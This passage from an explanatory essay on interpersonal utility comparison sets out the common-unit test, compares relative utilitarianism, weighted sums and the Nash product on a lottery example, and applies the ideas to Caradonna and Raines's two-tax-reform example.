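Not every set of utilities passes. To test one, take an outcome x that we can describe by several quantities. A person's gradient at x is the list of rates at which her utility rises with each quantity. A common unit needs a small change v that raises everyone's utility at a rate of 1:

v · gradientᵢ = 1 for every person i

where the dot means that we multiply matching entries and add up the results. Now suppose we can find weights that add up to 1, some of them possibly negative, such that the weighted sum of everyone's gradients is zero. Taking the product of this sum with v gives 0. But each gradient contributes its weight times 1, so the product must also equal 1. No such v can exist.

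Caradonna and Raines prove that, apart from certain irregular cases, this is the only obstacle. With two people and two quantities, we can draw each person's gradient as an arrow from the origin. A common unit exists if the line through the tips of the two arrows never passes through the origin. If Ann's gradient is (1, 2) and Bob's is (2, 1), the change (⅓, ⅓) raises both utilities at a rate of 1. If Bob's gradient is instead (2, 4), he wants the same things as Ann on a doubled scale, and the line passes through the origin.

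The test applies to particular utilities, and rescaling them is often enough to pass it. But rescaling doesn't help if no change would make everyone better off. For example, if the only options are plans A and B and the lotteries between them, any change that makes Ann better off makes Bob worse off, so they have no common unit.

### Three units for the same lotteries

The choice of unit leads to different rules for people who maximize expected utility. Suppose Ann and Bob will both receive the same prize of $0, $50 or $100. Each has a utility of 0 for $0 and 1 for $100, but Ann's utility for $50 is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.3. They can have either $50 for certain or an even chance of $100 or $0.

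One kind of common unit is the utility each person gains when probability moves from one prize to another. If it moves from $0 to $100, everyone's utilities have the same range and the rule is relative utilitarianism. If it moves from $0 to $50, we have to divide Ann's utilities by 0.8 and Bob's by 0.3, which gives another of Harsanyi's weighted sums.

A different kind of unit is a change that multiplies the chances of all the better prizes by the same number, for example by raising the chance of each of the two better prizes from 10 to 20 percent. Everyone's expected gain over the worst prize then doubles, so its logarithm rises by the same amount for everyone. The sum of these logarithms ranks lotteries in the same order as the Nash product.

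| Rule | What the unit does | $50 for certain | Even chance of $100 or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative utilitarianism | Moves probability from $0 to $100 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Another weighted sum | Moves probability from $0 to $50 | 2.0 | 2.29 |
| Nash product | Multiplies the chances of the better prizes | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Relative utilitarianism favors the certain $50, and the other two rules favor the gamble. The planner uses a common unit in each row.

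Caradonna and Raines prove that, if people's preferences are varied enough, the only possible units are these two kinds and mixtures of them. Many rules therefore don't correspond to any common unit in such a group. One is adding up the square roots of people's expected utilities, as a prioritarian might.

The restriction doesn't help with Ann and Bob's original choice. If the unit moves probability from an even mixture of plans C and E to plan B, it raises Ann's utility by 3 and Bob's by 5, so c is 5/3 and A wins. If it instead moves the same probability to an even mixture of A and B, Ann gains 5 and Bob gains 2.5, so c is 0.5 and B wins. The right mixtures of the five plans can give a common unit for every positive value of c.

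### Two tax reforms

Caradonna and Raines use a tax example to show that their theory can change a decision. Three households with incomes of 1, 1 and 2 buy two goods, both priced at 1. They spend 20, 50 and 80 percent of their incomes on the first good. Reform A raises the price of the first good and reform B raises the price of the second. To a first approximation, both reforms raise the same revenue.

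Economists often measure a household's welfare with a money metric, which is the income the household would need at fixed reference prices to be as well off as it is now. With reference prices of 2 and 1, the sum of the three households' money metrics is higher under reform B. But these money metrics fail the geometric test. When a household has one unit of each good, the weighted sum of the three gradients is zero with weights of 6, −9 and 4, and these weights add up to 1.

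The households do have a common unit, an equal percentage increase in the amounts of both goods. Reform A does less harm when measured in this unit. Caradonna and Raines conclude that the sum of money metrics is incoherent because it is not based on any common unit.

Another common unit also fits all three households, but it favors reform B. It leaves the first good unchanged and adds t to the square root of the amount of the second. The table shows the weight each measure gives a dollar for each household, and the total loss from each reform.

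| Measure | Value of a dollar to households 1, 2 and 3 | Loss from A | Loss from B | Better reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same percentage of both goods | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.88 | A |
| Money metrics | 1.11, 1.33, 1.67 | 1.55 | 1.31 | B |
| Square root of the second good | 0.56, 0.71, 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.66 | B |

If a dollar counted the same for every household, the reforms would tie, since both take the same total from the households. The result therefore depends on whose dollars count for more. Household 3 is the richest and buys most of the first good, so it bears most of the cost of reform A. The percentage unit gives Household 3's dollars half the weight of the others', while the square-root unit gives them the most weight.

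The example shows that a planner can't defend adding these money metrics by saying that they are amounts of one thing, but it doesn't show that reform B is the wrong choice. As Caradonna and Raines accept, choosing among admissible units takes economic or ethical judgment. More data on what the households buy could rule out a unit that doesn't fit one of them, but the percentage and square-root units both fit everything these three households would ever buy. If there is a hidden fact about how much a dollar matters to each household, at most one of the two units can be right, and the households' purchases will never show which.
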